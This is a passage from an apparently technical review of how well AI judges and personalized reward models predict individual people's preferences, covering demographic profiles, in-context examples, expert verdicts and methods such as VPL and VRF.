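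Even accurate knowledge of a group's preferences often wouldn't change a judge's choice. Suppose 70% of women and 55% of men prefer a ghost story to a comic one. A judge that knows the reader's gender should still pick the ghost story for everyone, so the information doesn't improve its accuracy. Demographic facts help a judge choose between two texts only when most people in the reader's group prefer a different text from most readers overall.

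### Splitting the data by text or by annotator

Demographic facts have looked more useful in studies that train a model on people's ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a small language model to predict how offensive an individual would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the comment's text, the model was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding demographic facts cut the error by about 10%, to 0.79, and so did adding survey answers about the person's experience of online content. Adding both cut it by 22%, to 0.69.

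This result may mean that people with similar backgrounds and opinions rate comments similarly, in which case the model could predict the ratings of someone new. Or the model may have learned to recognize particular annotators. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so most full profiles identified a single annotator.

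How researchers split the data determines whether they test a model on annotators it has already seen or on new ones. Suppose Ana is the only 34-year-old Spanish nurse among the annotators, and she rates comments harshly. In a split by text, the test comments are new, but Ana's ratings of other comments are in the training data. The model can learn that her combination of traits goes with harsh ratings without learning anything about nurses or Spaniards. In a split by annotator, all of Ana's ratings are in the test data, so the model can predict them only if people with similar descriptions rate comments as she does. The same is true when a persona-prompted judge is used for a new user.

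*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. The model received the text alone or with four demographic facts about the annotator, an identification number for the annotator, or both. When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training, the demographic facts helped a little and the number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. When the test annotators were new, neither improved noticeably on the text alone.

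They then checked for which annotators the predictions had improved in the split by text. The gains were largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for those with a common combination. This is what would happen if the model used the profiles to identify individual annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues divided their data by comment, so the same people could appear in training and testing. Adding identification numbers to the text raised their model's error from 0.88 to 0.92, which seems to count against the name-tag explanation, but they suspect that the model made poor use of bare numbers. An earlier system by Gordon and colleagues, tested on the same data, had an error of 0.61 with identification numbers and demographic facts, compared with 0.81 with demographic facts alone.

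Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier studies underrated demographics by using one attribute at a time. Their model combines eight or nine attributes and learns similar representations for annotators who label texts alike. On hate speech, it had an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for the best model without demographic information. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more of the texts a person called hateful and wrongly flags fewer others.

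This doesn't settle the dispute. First, Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, and at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test data also appeared in training. Richer combinations of attributes are also closer to unique, so they should help a model that uses them to recognize individual annotators. Second, the advantage depends on which software turns the texts into numbers. With the alternative RoBERTa, a model trained only on majority labels scored 0.702, almost the same as the demographic model's 0.710. Calling every text hateful would score about 0.60.

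### Stating the preference outright

A description can also state a person's tastes, for example that Ana dislikes sentimental endings. A judge can check that against the text, whereas her age and job only help if the judge knows how they relate to taste in endings. The survey answers that Fleisig and colleagues used are a mild version of this. The most useful single fact they tried was whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem, but alone it cut the error only from 0.88 to 0.87, so it was useful mainly in combination with others.

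Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, built a judge around explicit preference statements, but the people concerned didn't write them. Three annotators each compared the same 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, spread over eight categories such as coding, role-play and creative writing. The method works separately for each category:

1. The researchers take ten of the pairs that the annotator has judged.
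2. For each pair, a model called DeepSeek-R1 writes a statement of why the user might have preferred the chosen answer.
3. The judge decides all ten pairs again under each statement.
4. The researchers find the group of statements whose majority vote best matches the annotator's choices.
5. The judge uses those statements, again by majority vote, on pairs it hasn't seen.

The table shows how often four judges matched the annotators.

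| Judge | All categories: plain | With statements | Creative writing: plain | With statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% | 67.9% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.0% | 70.7% | 61.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.9% | 71.2% | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.9% | 72.8% | 61.5% | 73.7% |

The average gain of 7.4 points is larger than the gains from demographic profiles on PRISM, though the data differ. It isn't clear how much of the gain reflects individual taste. Qwen2.5 14B gained 15.5 points on coding and 13.9 on logic, where annotators should disagree less about what makes a good answer. The statements may have described standards that all three annotators shared. Voting over several statements could also cancel some of the judge's random errors. For instance, when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, Llama 3.1 8B picked the same answer 68% of the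 time with the statements and 60% without them.

Because all three annotators judged the same pairs, the researchers could give the judge one annotator's statements and test it on another's choices. If accuracy stayed the same, the statements would contain little that is specific to one person's taste. Li and colleagues' main results don't include this test, and three people would be a small sample for it.

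The method also needs 80 labelled pairs per person, so it can't work when the judge has only a description of the reader. Asking readers to write their own statements would avoid the labelling, but Ryan and colleagues point out that people may not know their preferences well enough to put them into words. Their system writes the persona from a user's past choices, and He and colleagues show the judge examples of such choices directly.

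## Judges shown a person's past choices

A judge that knows only that Ana is a 34-year-old nurse from Spain still has to guess how she feels about ghost stories. Her earlier choices between stories are more direct evidence. An annotator-conditioned judge uses that evidence in three steps:

1. Ana judges a set of pairs, say 40, and researchers record her choice each time.
2. The researchers put some of those pairs into the judge's prompt, each with her choice attached, so that the model can pick up the pattern. This is called in-context learning. If they have enough data, they can also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it by further training on such judgments.
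3. The judge predicts Ana's choices on new pairs, and the researchers compare the predictions with what she actually chose.

### Past ratings compared with descriptions

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much a person's past ratings reveal compared with a description of that person. They trained a small language model to predict ratings on tasks such as opinion surveys and spotting hate speech. One version was given no information about the rater. Others were given the rater's demographics, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short text that another model wrote from those ratings. They tested the model on raters who were not in the training data, so it could not rely on memorized information about them.

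On the four large datasets, earlier ratings generally helped most, followed by value profiles and then demographic facts. Demographic facts added little except on a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was informative. The best profiles kept over 70% of the gain from earlier ratings. For example, if the model's average error is 1.00 with no information and 0.80 with earlier ratings, a profile that keeps 70% of the gain brings the error to 0.86. Profiles lose some information, but a person can read and correct them.

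*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won a 2025 contest on predicting individual annotators' labels. Sorensen and Choi put as many of an annotator's earlier ratings into the prompt as would fit, and also fine-tuned the system on each dataset. In one of the two largest datasets, annotators judged whether short online exchanges were ironic, and in the other they rated how sarcastic a reply was.

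| System | Irony: wrong labels | Sarcasm: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 31.6% | 0.239 |
| Many past ratings, no fine-tuning on the dataset | 31.6% | 0.191 |
| Fine-tuning, one past rating | 30.5% | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuning and many past ratings | 28.9% | 0.156 |

Both parts of the system helped, but on irony the two together did less than three points better than always predicting the most frequent label. Putting past ratings in the prompt did no better than that baseline until the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

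### How PersonaJudge works

He and colleagues tested the approach on choices between chatbot replies, using a method they call PersonaJudge. Their 32 annotators were professionals from an in-house team. In one task, annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and chose the more helpful one or "neutral". In the other, they judged which reply was more harmless. Each task had 700 conversations, with three annotators per conversation and 100 judgments per annotator. Ten people did both tasks.

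The interface also logged annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses as they worked. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of the session and explained their decisions aloud. A judgment took just under a minute, and an explanation took about five.

For each annotator and task, He and colleagues kept 40 judgments as a pool of examples and tested the judge on the other 60. The prompt told the model to imitate the person in the examples and ignore its own preferences. It made each prediction in two steps:

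1. Would this annotator have any preference between the replies? The prompt included up to eight of the annotator's earlier judgments, half of them neutral where possible. If the model answered no, the prediction was "neutral".
2. If the model answered yes, which reply would the annotator prefer? A second prompt used only examples in which the annotator had a preference, balanced between the first reply and the second.

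The experiment tested all 64 combinations of four models (two versions of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier), four numbers of examples and four kinds of example. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and numbers of examples. Uniform guessing would score 0.333.

| What each example contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Judgment only | 0.489 | 0.501 |
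| Judgment and interface log | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Judgment and spoken reasoning | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| All three | 0.469 | 0.510 |

Spoken reasoning improved accuracy, while interface logs lowered it. He and colleagues suggest that an explanation gives the model the person's reasons for a decision, while clicks and pauses are only indirectly related to those reasons. More examples improved accuracy up to about four, after which it barely rose.

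The setup that He and colleagues recommend is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that include reasoning. It scored 0.581 on harmlessness and 0.558 on helpfulness, compared with 0.482 and 0.500 for the same model without examples. It was one of 64 setups scored on the same test items, so part of its lead may be luck. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant gain in only three of the 64 setups on harmlessness and in none on helpfulness.

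### Whose examples?

Examples might help a judge simply by showing it how the task works. To check this, He and colleagues compared predictions made with different people's examples. If Ana and Ben judged the same pair, for instance, the researchers scored the judge's prediction for Ben, made using Ben's examples, against Ana's choice.

On harmlessness, the judge's accuracy was 0.477 with a person's own examples and 0.450 with other people's. On helpfulness, it was 0.515 and 0.471. These differences of three to four points are the clearest evidence that the judge learned something about individuals. Other people's examples were about as good as no examples on harmlessness, and somewhat worse than none on helpfulness.

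On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example and a four-point advantage with eight, as expected if the judge gradually learns about a person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one example. This may be partly because the researchers skipped the first step for two annotators who rarely chose neutral, so the judge could benefit from a fact about them that wasn't in the examples.

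### Learning to say "neutral"

Most of the average improvement seems to come from predicting when people have no preference. Annotators chose neutral on 43.9% of harmlessness pairs and 31.1% of helpfulness pairs. Without examples, the models chose neutral on at most 4% of pairs, so they got nearly all of the neutral pairs wrong. Their accuracy of 0.452 on harmlessness therefore implies that they were right on roughly 80% of the pairs where the annotator had a preference.

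Averaged over all 64 setups, judges given examples matched 36% of the neutral judgments on harmlessness and about 58% of the others. Many of the errors that the examples introduced were preferences that the judge mistook for neutrality. On pairs where the annotator had a preference, the judge picked the opposite reply about 22% of the time with examples and roughly 20% without them. On helpfulness, that rate was between 25% and 30% with or without examples. On average, the examples taught the judge something about when a person would be neutral and very little about which reply the person would prefer.

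Even with examples, the models chose neutral on only 10% to 20% of pairs. The balanced prompt may be one reason. If half of every reader's examples are neutral, the examples don't show that Ana is neutral on 70% of pairs and Ben on 10%. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), from another team in the contest that Sorensen and Choi won, suggests that choosing examples by their labels helps a model calibrate its predictions, but the results were not fully conclusive.

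### When a person departs from the consensus

If a judge models individuals, it should predict some of the cases in which a person disagrees with everyone else. He et al. call this the decisive test. They took pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed and looked at the judgments that differed from that majority, which made up 20.2% of judgments on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. A judge that always predicted the majority label would get all of these wrong. Averaged over all setups, PersonaJudge got 36.7% right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness.

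He and colleagues conclude that the judge picks up a real but modest signal about the individual annotator. The test is weaker than it sounds, because a uniform guess among three labels would be right 33% of the time. They also found that the judge departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often on pairs where the annotator did. But some pairs are harder to call, and a judge that knows nothing about the annotator could waver on the same pairs that divide people. Rerunning the test with another annotator's examples would separate the two explanations.

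Three simple predictors put the overall accuracy in context. All the figures below are for pairs with a majority label.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The human majority on that pair ("oracle") | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| PersonaJudge, average of all setups | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| The person's own most frequent label | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| The most frequent label overall | 0.451 | 0.343 |

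The first predictor is an oracle because it uses human labels that the judge never sees. The person's own vote also counts toward the majority, which inflates the predictor's score. If three people chose among three labels at random, the majority label would still match a given person's label 71% of the time on pairs that have a majority.

A fairer comparison is with one other annotator. When a pair has a majority, its three annotators are either unanimous or split two to one, and in each split one annotator departs from the majority. A departure rate of 20.2% therefore means that about 61% of the harmlessness pairs were split. Two annotators agree on every unanimous pair and, on average, a third of the split ones, so they agree on about 60% of harmlessness pairs. The same calculation gives 53% for helpfulness. Copying another annotator's answer would therefore beat the average PersonaJudge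 setup on harmlessness and roughly tie with it on helpfulness.

The most damaging comparison for PersonaJudge is with a baseline that always predicts the person's most frequent label. Across all test pairs, PersonaJudge was 1.9 points worse than this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended setup beat the baseline by eight or nine points on each task, though the warning about picking one setup out of 64 applies here too.

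### SynthesizeMe

Past choices don't say why a person made them. If Ana preferred a chatbot answer that was both shorter and funnier, either quality could be the reason. Ryan and colleagues designed a method called SynthesizeMe that guesses at reasons, checks the guesses against other choices by the same user, and writes a persona from the ones that survive. It divides a user's earlier choices into a training part and a smaller validation part, and then works as follows:

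1. The model reads a pair from the training part, with no information about the user, and explains which answer the user might prefer and why. If it predicts the wrong answer, the method discards the explanation. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the training pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the validation choices.
2. The model reads the surviving explanations and choices and writes a description of the user.
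3. With that description in the prompt, the model explains the training choices again. After another ten trials, the method keeps the set of examples that best predicts the validation choices.

The judge evaluates new pairs using a final prompt that contains the persona and the selected examples. Ryan and colleagues also used a search to choose the instructions for writing a persona. They had software rewrite the instructions and kept the version whose personas best predicted the choices of a separate group of users.

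To test the method, they built PersonalRewardBench from 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM. The PRISM part is the harder subset they also used to test demographic profiles, and they filtered the Chatbot Arena pairs the same way. Every user had at least five pairs before this filtering. They tested the judge on the latest 30% of each user's choices, so it always predicted later choices from earlier ones.

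The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the test users. The Chatbot Arena figures for the prompted judges could be off by about four points and the PRISM figures by about one.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
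| Trained reward model, same for every user | 71.5% | 63.5% |

Past choices helped, but the persona added nothing for this model. The persona did help the middle-sized Llama 3.1 8B, which rose on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona alone and to 61.6% with both a persona and past choices. Ryan and colleagues used instructions from the 70B model for these two results. Newer models gained less. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM but fell from 68.1% to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues suspect that its developers may have trained it on the public Chatbot Arena data.

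The personas may be weak because the method has little data for checking them. The median Chatbot Arena user had seven pairs, and only 20% of them, about one pair, are used for validation, so most of the ten candidate sets would tie. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, so users with long histories might benefit more.

Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas fit the right people. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and an AI model judged whether each persona strongly matched the statement. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement in 56% of cases and a random user's in about 47%. Much of a typical persona would therefore fit almost anyone.

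The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the case for personalization. Ryan and colleagues trained this reward model on many users' choices without identifying the users, and it beat every prompted judge. Adding SynthesizeMe prompts to it made no reliable difference. On these pairs, general-purpose judges were missing something about what Chatbot Arena and PRISM users like as a group, and learning that helped more than seeing a handful of one user's choices.

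Two other papers found little benefit from prompting. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a SynthesizeMe-style judge built on a small model was right on 49.9% of pairs, about chance. However, that test counted the answer that shared more wording with a reference text as correct, which is a poor measure of anyone's preference. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that AI judges were unreliable at predicting real users' satisfaction, whether the prompt contained zero, three or six examples.

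### Single experts' verdicts on stories

Few studies have tried to predict how one particular expert will judge a story. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 48 stories from *The New Yorker* and three older chatbots. Three experts each answered five yes-or-no questions about every story, such as whether it avoids clichés, and explained their answers, for a total of 720 verdicts.

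Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues measure how much an expert's explanation would surprise a model. They compute one score from the story, the question and a number that identifies the expert, and another with the expert's explanation in place of the number. The difference is the "curiosity score". A second model predicts yes or no from the story, the question and the curiosity score. They also train the first model to recognize which expert wrote an explanation.

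With the new method, four small Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) had a Cohen's kappa with the experts of 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for models trained to write an explanation and a verdict. GPT-5, given one example by the same expert, had a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for the new method.

This is weak evidence of personalization, for several reasons:

- The formula for the curiosity score needs the expert's explanation of the very verdict that the judge has to predict. Nobody has such an explanation for a new story. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe the testing stage as using only the story and question, without saying what replaces the explanation.
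- A plain classifier that received the story, the question and the expert's number did slightly better than the curiosity method on the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 against 0.52 and 0.59. It did worse on the two larger ones.
- Training the model to recognize the expert made no difference to the results on the expert data.
- The expert's number takes only three values, although ten experts judged the collection. One number may therefore stand for several people.

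A simple rule that ignores the individual expert would also do well on this dataset, because experts said yes far more often about *New Yorker* stories than about the chatbots' stories. Based on the published pass rates, saying yes to every *New Yorker* story and no to everything else would match about 84% of the 720 verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.60. That is higher than any of the curiosity models achieved. A test of individual taste would need stories of similar quality on which the experts disagree because their tastes differ.

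### Experts and business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, ran a cleaner comparison using PBIG-DATA, a dataset of expert scores for 307 product ideas. AI systems wrote the ideas based on patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. Experts with at least five years' experience in the field gave 3,109 scores across six criteria.

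The experts disagreed even though they used the same written scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was often close to zero. It ranged from −0.28 for technical validity among the chemistry experts to 0.48 for market size among the language technology experts. Hirota and colleagues found that experts agreed more on which ideas they ranked in their upper half, and infer that the disagreement is structured rather than random. But their measure of this overlap isn't corrected for chance. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and several of the reported values are only a little higher.

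The researchers then compared three judges. The first received only the scoring instructions. The aggregate judge also received up to nine examples scored by other experts, and the personal judge received the same number scored by the expert it had to predict. No example came from the same patent as the idea being tested. The aggregate judge is similar to the PersonaJudge test that used other people's examples.

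Personal judges did better on most criteria, and judges given only the instructions often agreed with the experts no better than chance. The table compares the other two kinds of judge. The first pair of columns shows GPT-5 mini's alpha with the expert. The second pair covers judges given nine examples and shows the share of the expert's top half of ideas that the judge also put in its top half. Chance would give about 0.50.

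| Criterion | Alpha: aggregate | Alpha: personal | Top half: aggregate | Top half: personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Need | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Some of the gain comes from learning how generously an expert scores. Alpha falls when a judge's scores are consistently higher or lower than the expert's. The experts' average scores varied most on need and market size, where GPT-5 mini gained the most. On need, personal examples doubled alpha but hardly changed which ideas the judge ranked in the top half, so they would be of little help to a company that wants to know which ideas an expert would shortlist. On market size and technical validity,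 personal examples improved the shortlist too.

In an example from Hirota and colleagues, one expert gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The idea was to customize the screens of medical record systems according to each user's role. The personal judge also gave it a 2, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea similarly and differed mainly in how much novelty they required for a high score.

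That example isn't typical of innovativeness, the criterion closest to creative taste. On that criterion, the aggregate judge was as good by alpha and clearly better at identifying the top half. The experts agreed with each other relatively well on innovativeness, with an alpha of 0.33 in language technology and 0.46 in chemistry. When experts share a standard, examples from several of them can convey it to a judge at least as well as examples from one.

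Hirota and colleagues conclude that a pooled label is a fragile target when experts disagree, and that organizations should show decision-makers the disagreement instead of averaging it. The results support this for some criteria but support using pooled examples for others, so a team would need to check each criterion separately.

The judges' stated confidence did not help in deciding when to trust them. Discarding predictions with confidence below 80, the threshold that Dong and colleagues used, removed fewer than one in 300.

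### Who is hard to predict

Accuracy varied widely from person to person in the PersonaJudge data. Averaged over all 64 setups, the judge matched a person's choices on between 37.5% and 56.5% of harmlessness pairs, depending on the person, and on between 38.6% and 65.5% of helpfulness pairs. He et al. found two traits associated with low accuracy.

Judges tend to be less accurate for people who often choose neutral. The correlation between a person's share of neutral judgments and the judge's accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness and −0.27 on harmlessness. Because the models rarely predict neutral, they are bound to do badly on someone who often chooses it. Judges without examples matched one annotator's harmlessness judgments only 5% to 18% of the time, which suggests that this person chose neutral on most pairs. With four examples, average accuracy for the same annotator rose to 0.775. Examples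 can therefore help a judge accurately predict someone whose habits it would otherwise miss.

How often a person gives neutral judgments seems to be a lasting habit. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the share of neutral judgments in one task correlated at 0.73 with the share in the other. The judge's accuracy on each person correlated at only 0.18 between the tasks. Ten people are too few to settle either point.

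The second trait is disagreeing with other annotators. He and colleagues measured how often a person's label differed from the majority label, this time calculated without that person's vote. The judge was less accurate for people who disagreed more often, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The link remained after they accounted for neutral judgments, but on helpfulness it was no longer quite statistically significant.

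A personal judge would be most useful for people who depart from the consensus, because a consensus judge already serves the others fairly well. But a person can depart from the consensus because of a stable minority taste or because of careless, inconsistent answers, and more examples would help a judge only with the first kind of person. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs again after a delay, so each annotator's noise ceiling is unknown, and the data can't show which kind of person the judge is failing on.

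## Reward models that learn individual preferences

The most accurate predictor that Ryan and colleagues tested was a reward model trained on many users' choices, which gave a text the same score for every user. A personalized reward model also learns from a large group, but its score depends on both the text and the user. In principle, it could learn what most readers like from thousands of people and what one reader likes from a few of that reader's own choices.

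### How opposite tastes cancel

Suppose Ana prefers the ghost story to the comic one, and Ben prefers the comic one. A shared reward model has a single gap $g$ between the two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the training penalty for their two choices is

$$-\ln\sigma(g) - \ln\sigma(-g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Ana's choice pushes the gap up with strength $1-\sigma(g)$, and Ben's pushes it down with strength $\sigma(g)$. These strengths are equal only when the gap is zero, where the total penalty is 1.39. At a gap of 2, Ana's part of the penalty falls to 0.13, but Ben's rises to 2.13. The trained model therefore gives the two stories equal scores and predicts that each reader has a 50% chance of choosing either one, just as it would for two stories that everyone found equally good.

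A personalized reward model can give Ana a gap of 2 and Ben a gap of −2, which cuts the total penalty to 0.25.

Averaging conflicting preferences can produce behavior that nobody wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of users who wanted a robot to cross a maze to different goals. The shared reward averaged their preferences, and the robot trained on it headed for a goal that suited neither group.

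### Ways to add the user

The most direct design represents each user as a list of numbers, called a user vector, and feeds it to the reward model along with the text. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together, so users who make similar choices end up with similar vectors. In PAL, a 2025 version of this design, the vector marks a point in a space of possible answers, and answers closer to that point score higher. This suits a reader who prefers moderately scary stories to both tame and terrifying ones.

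A long vector is hard to learn from a few choices. Reward factorization reduces what the model must learn about each person. All users share a few scoring functions $\phi_k$, and each user $u$ has one weight $w_{u,k}$ per function:

$$r_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x)$$

This is the weighted sum that Marco and colleagues started from, except that the model learns the functions, or dimensions, from people's choices instead of taking them from text-analysis software.

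If the dimensions happened to be suspense and humor, the earlier scores would put the ghost story 0.9 ahead for Ana and 1.9 behind for Ben. With those gaps, the Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana a 71% chance of preferring the ghost story and Ben a 13% chance.

Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, use this structure, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper, adopts it as the field's standard model. LoRe requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to 1, so with a single dimension it cannot represent both a reader who likes ghosts and one who dislikes them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one dimension, LoRe was right on 51% of pairs, while a version that allows negative weights was right on 89%. LoRe needed a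 second dimension to reach similar accuracy.

Eldagla and colleagues also split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Training penalizes large deviations from the shared weights $\bar{w}$, so a user with few choices gets weights close to them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split between shared weights and individual deviations for image generators, and finds it most useful when each user provides only a few choices.

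A method called MaxMin-RLHF stops short of individuals and learns one reward per group of users.

### Inferring a user from a few choices

Poddar and colleagues introduced a way to produce the user vector without training on each new person. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), works as follows:

1. A language model turns the answers in several of the user's past choices into lists of numbers.
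2. A second network, the encoder, turns those lists into a probability distribution over possible user vectors, with a mean and a variance for each number in the vector.
3. The method draws a vector from that distribution, and the reward model uses it to score new texts.

Training improves predictions of the user's other choices and penalizes distributions that are far from a common starting distribution. The spread of a user's distribution shows how uncertain the model is about that user, which helps in choosing what to ask next. In simulated robot tasks, picking the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

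Personal reward scores are also hard to compare across users. A choice between two texts shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so one user's scores may spread far more widely than another's. To put the scores on a common scale, Poddar and colleagues replace each one with the average probability that the user would prefer that text to others in the data.

Variational preference learning (VPL) was tested on two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices and a shared reward model predicted 49.8%. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Both tests excluded pairs on which all the users agreed, so the two users disagreed on every remaining pair and a shared model could hardly beat 50%. Real readers agree much more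 often, so personalization can improve predictions less.

### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization (VRF) combines shared dimensions with a distribution over each user's preferences. They argue that earlier factorization methods estimate each person's weights in isolation and treat an estimate from three choices as just as reliable as one from thirty. VPL represents uncertainty, but they say it can suffer from posterior collapse when choices are scarce. The encoder then produces nearly the same distribution for everyone, so the user vector carries almost no information.

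VRF scores a text for a user in four steps:

1. **Encode each choice.** A small language model turns the preferred and rejected answers into lists of numbers. A further network turns each pair of lists into a bell curve with a mean and a variance in each of 64 directions.
2. **Combine the curves.** The method multiplies the curves into one, so that narrower curves count for more. In one direction, a curve with mean 1 and variance 0.5 and a curve with mean 0 and variance 1 combine into one with mean 0.67 and variance 0.33.
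3. **Find the weights.** VRF also learns 8 to 12 "preference bases", which are bell curves in the same space. The closer the user's curve is to a base, in both position and width, the more weight that base gets. The weights add up to 1.
4. **Score the text.** Each base has its own scoring function, and the user's score is the weighted sum.

During training, VRF makes less confident predictions when the bases disagree. If $\mu$ is the weighted average gap between two answers and $s^2$ is the weighted variance of the gaps across bases, the predicted probability is

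$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a reader has equal weights on two bases. One puts the ghost story 3 points ahead, and the other puts it 1 point behind. The average gap is 1, which would normally give a 73% probability that the reader prefers the ghost story. Because the variance is 4, VRF predicts 65% instead. The choice also has less effect on training because the bases disagree. Two further terms push the bases apart and keep users' curves near them.

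The uncertainty estimate fails to reflect contradictions between choices. The combined variance in step 2 depends only on the variances of the separate curves, each of which the network computes from a single choice. Two contradictory choices therefore give as narrow a curve as two consistent ones, unless each choice looked ambiguous by itself. The contradiction affects only the mean, which lands somewhere in between.

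Lee and colleagues compared VRF with other methods on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each of 2,000 simulated users is a random weighting of ten existing reward models. The second dataset has judgments by 40 human annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The third has choices by 1,246 PRISM participants, with about nine choices per person for learning and nine for testing. Half the users in each dataset were left out of training. The table shows average accuracy for users included in training and for new users.

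| Reward model | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

(The simulated users are the most diverse of three sets, and the Reddit annotators each provided 150 choices for training.)

VRF beat the shared model by 4.9 points on simulated users but by only about two points on real people. The simulated users suit the method especially well because their tastes are weighted sums of a few scoring functions. The older personalized methods did worse than the shared model on simulated users and at most 0.8 points better on real people.

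Even VRF's two-point advantage may not come entirely from knowledge about individuals. When Lee and colleagues replaced the uncertainty-adjusted penalty with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model. Much of the advantage may therefore come from more cautious training, which could help a shared model too. The caution did improve calibration on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7.

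Researchers still usually test these models on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a newer design that updates part of the reward model on a user's past choices just before scoring. Its benchmarks include PersonalLLM and Poddar and colleagues' two sets of simulated users.

### Switching off the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues ran a more direct check. Their method separates the shared weights from the personal deviations, so they could set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy fell. They used PRISM and 200 users from Community Alignment, a large collection of people's choices between AI answers. Those users had a median of 225 pairs each.

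On Community Alignment, the full model was right on about 67% of new pairs, three percentage points more than the ready-made reward model it started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The personal part didn't help even the 37 users with at least 250 pairs, so a lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the result. On both datasets, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did.

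The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. For simulated users, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with half the users favoring a quality and half disliking it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the planted preference was large, so weaker tastes could still have gone undetected. They trained only the weights on top of a frozen language model, so if that model doesn't represent what makes Ana like an ending, no set of weights can recover it. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model, which might explain part of their small gain.

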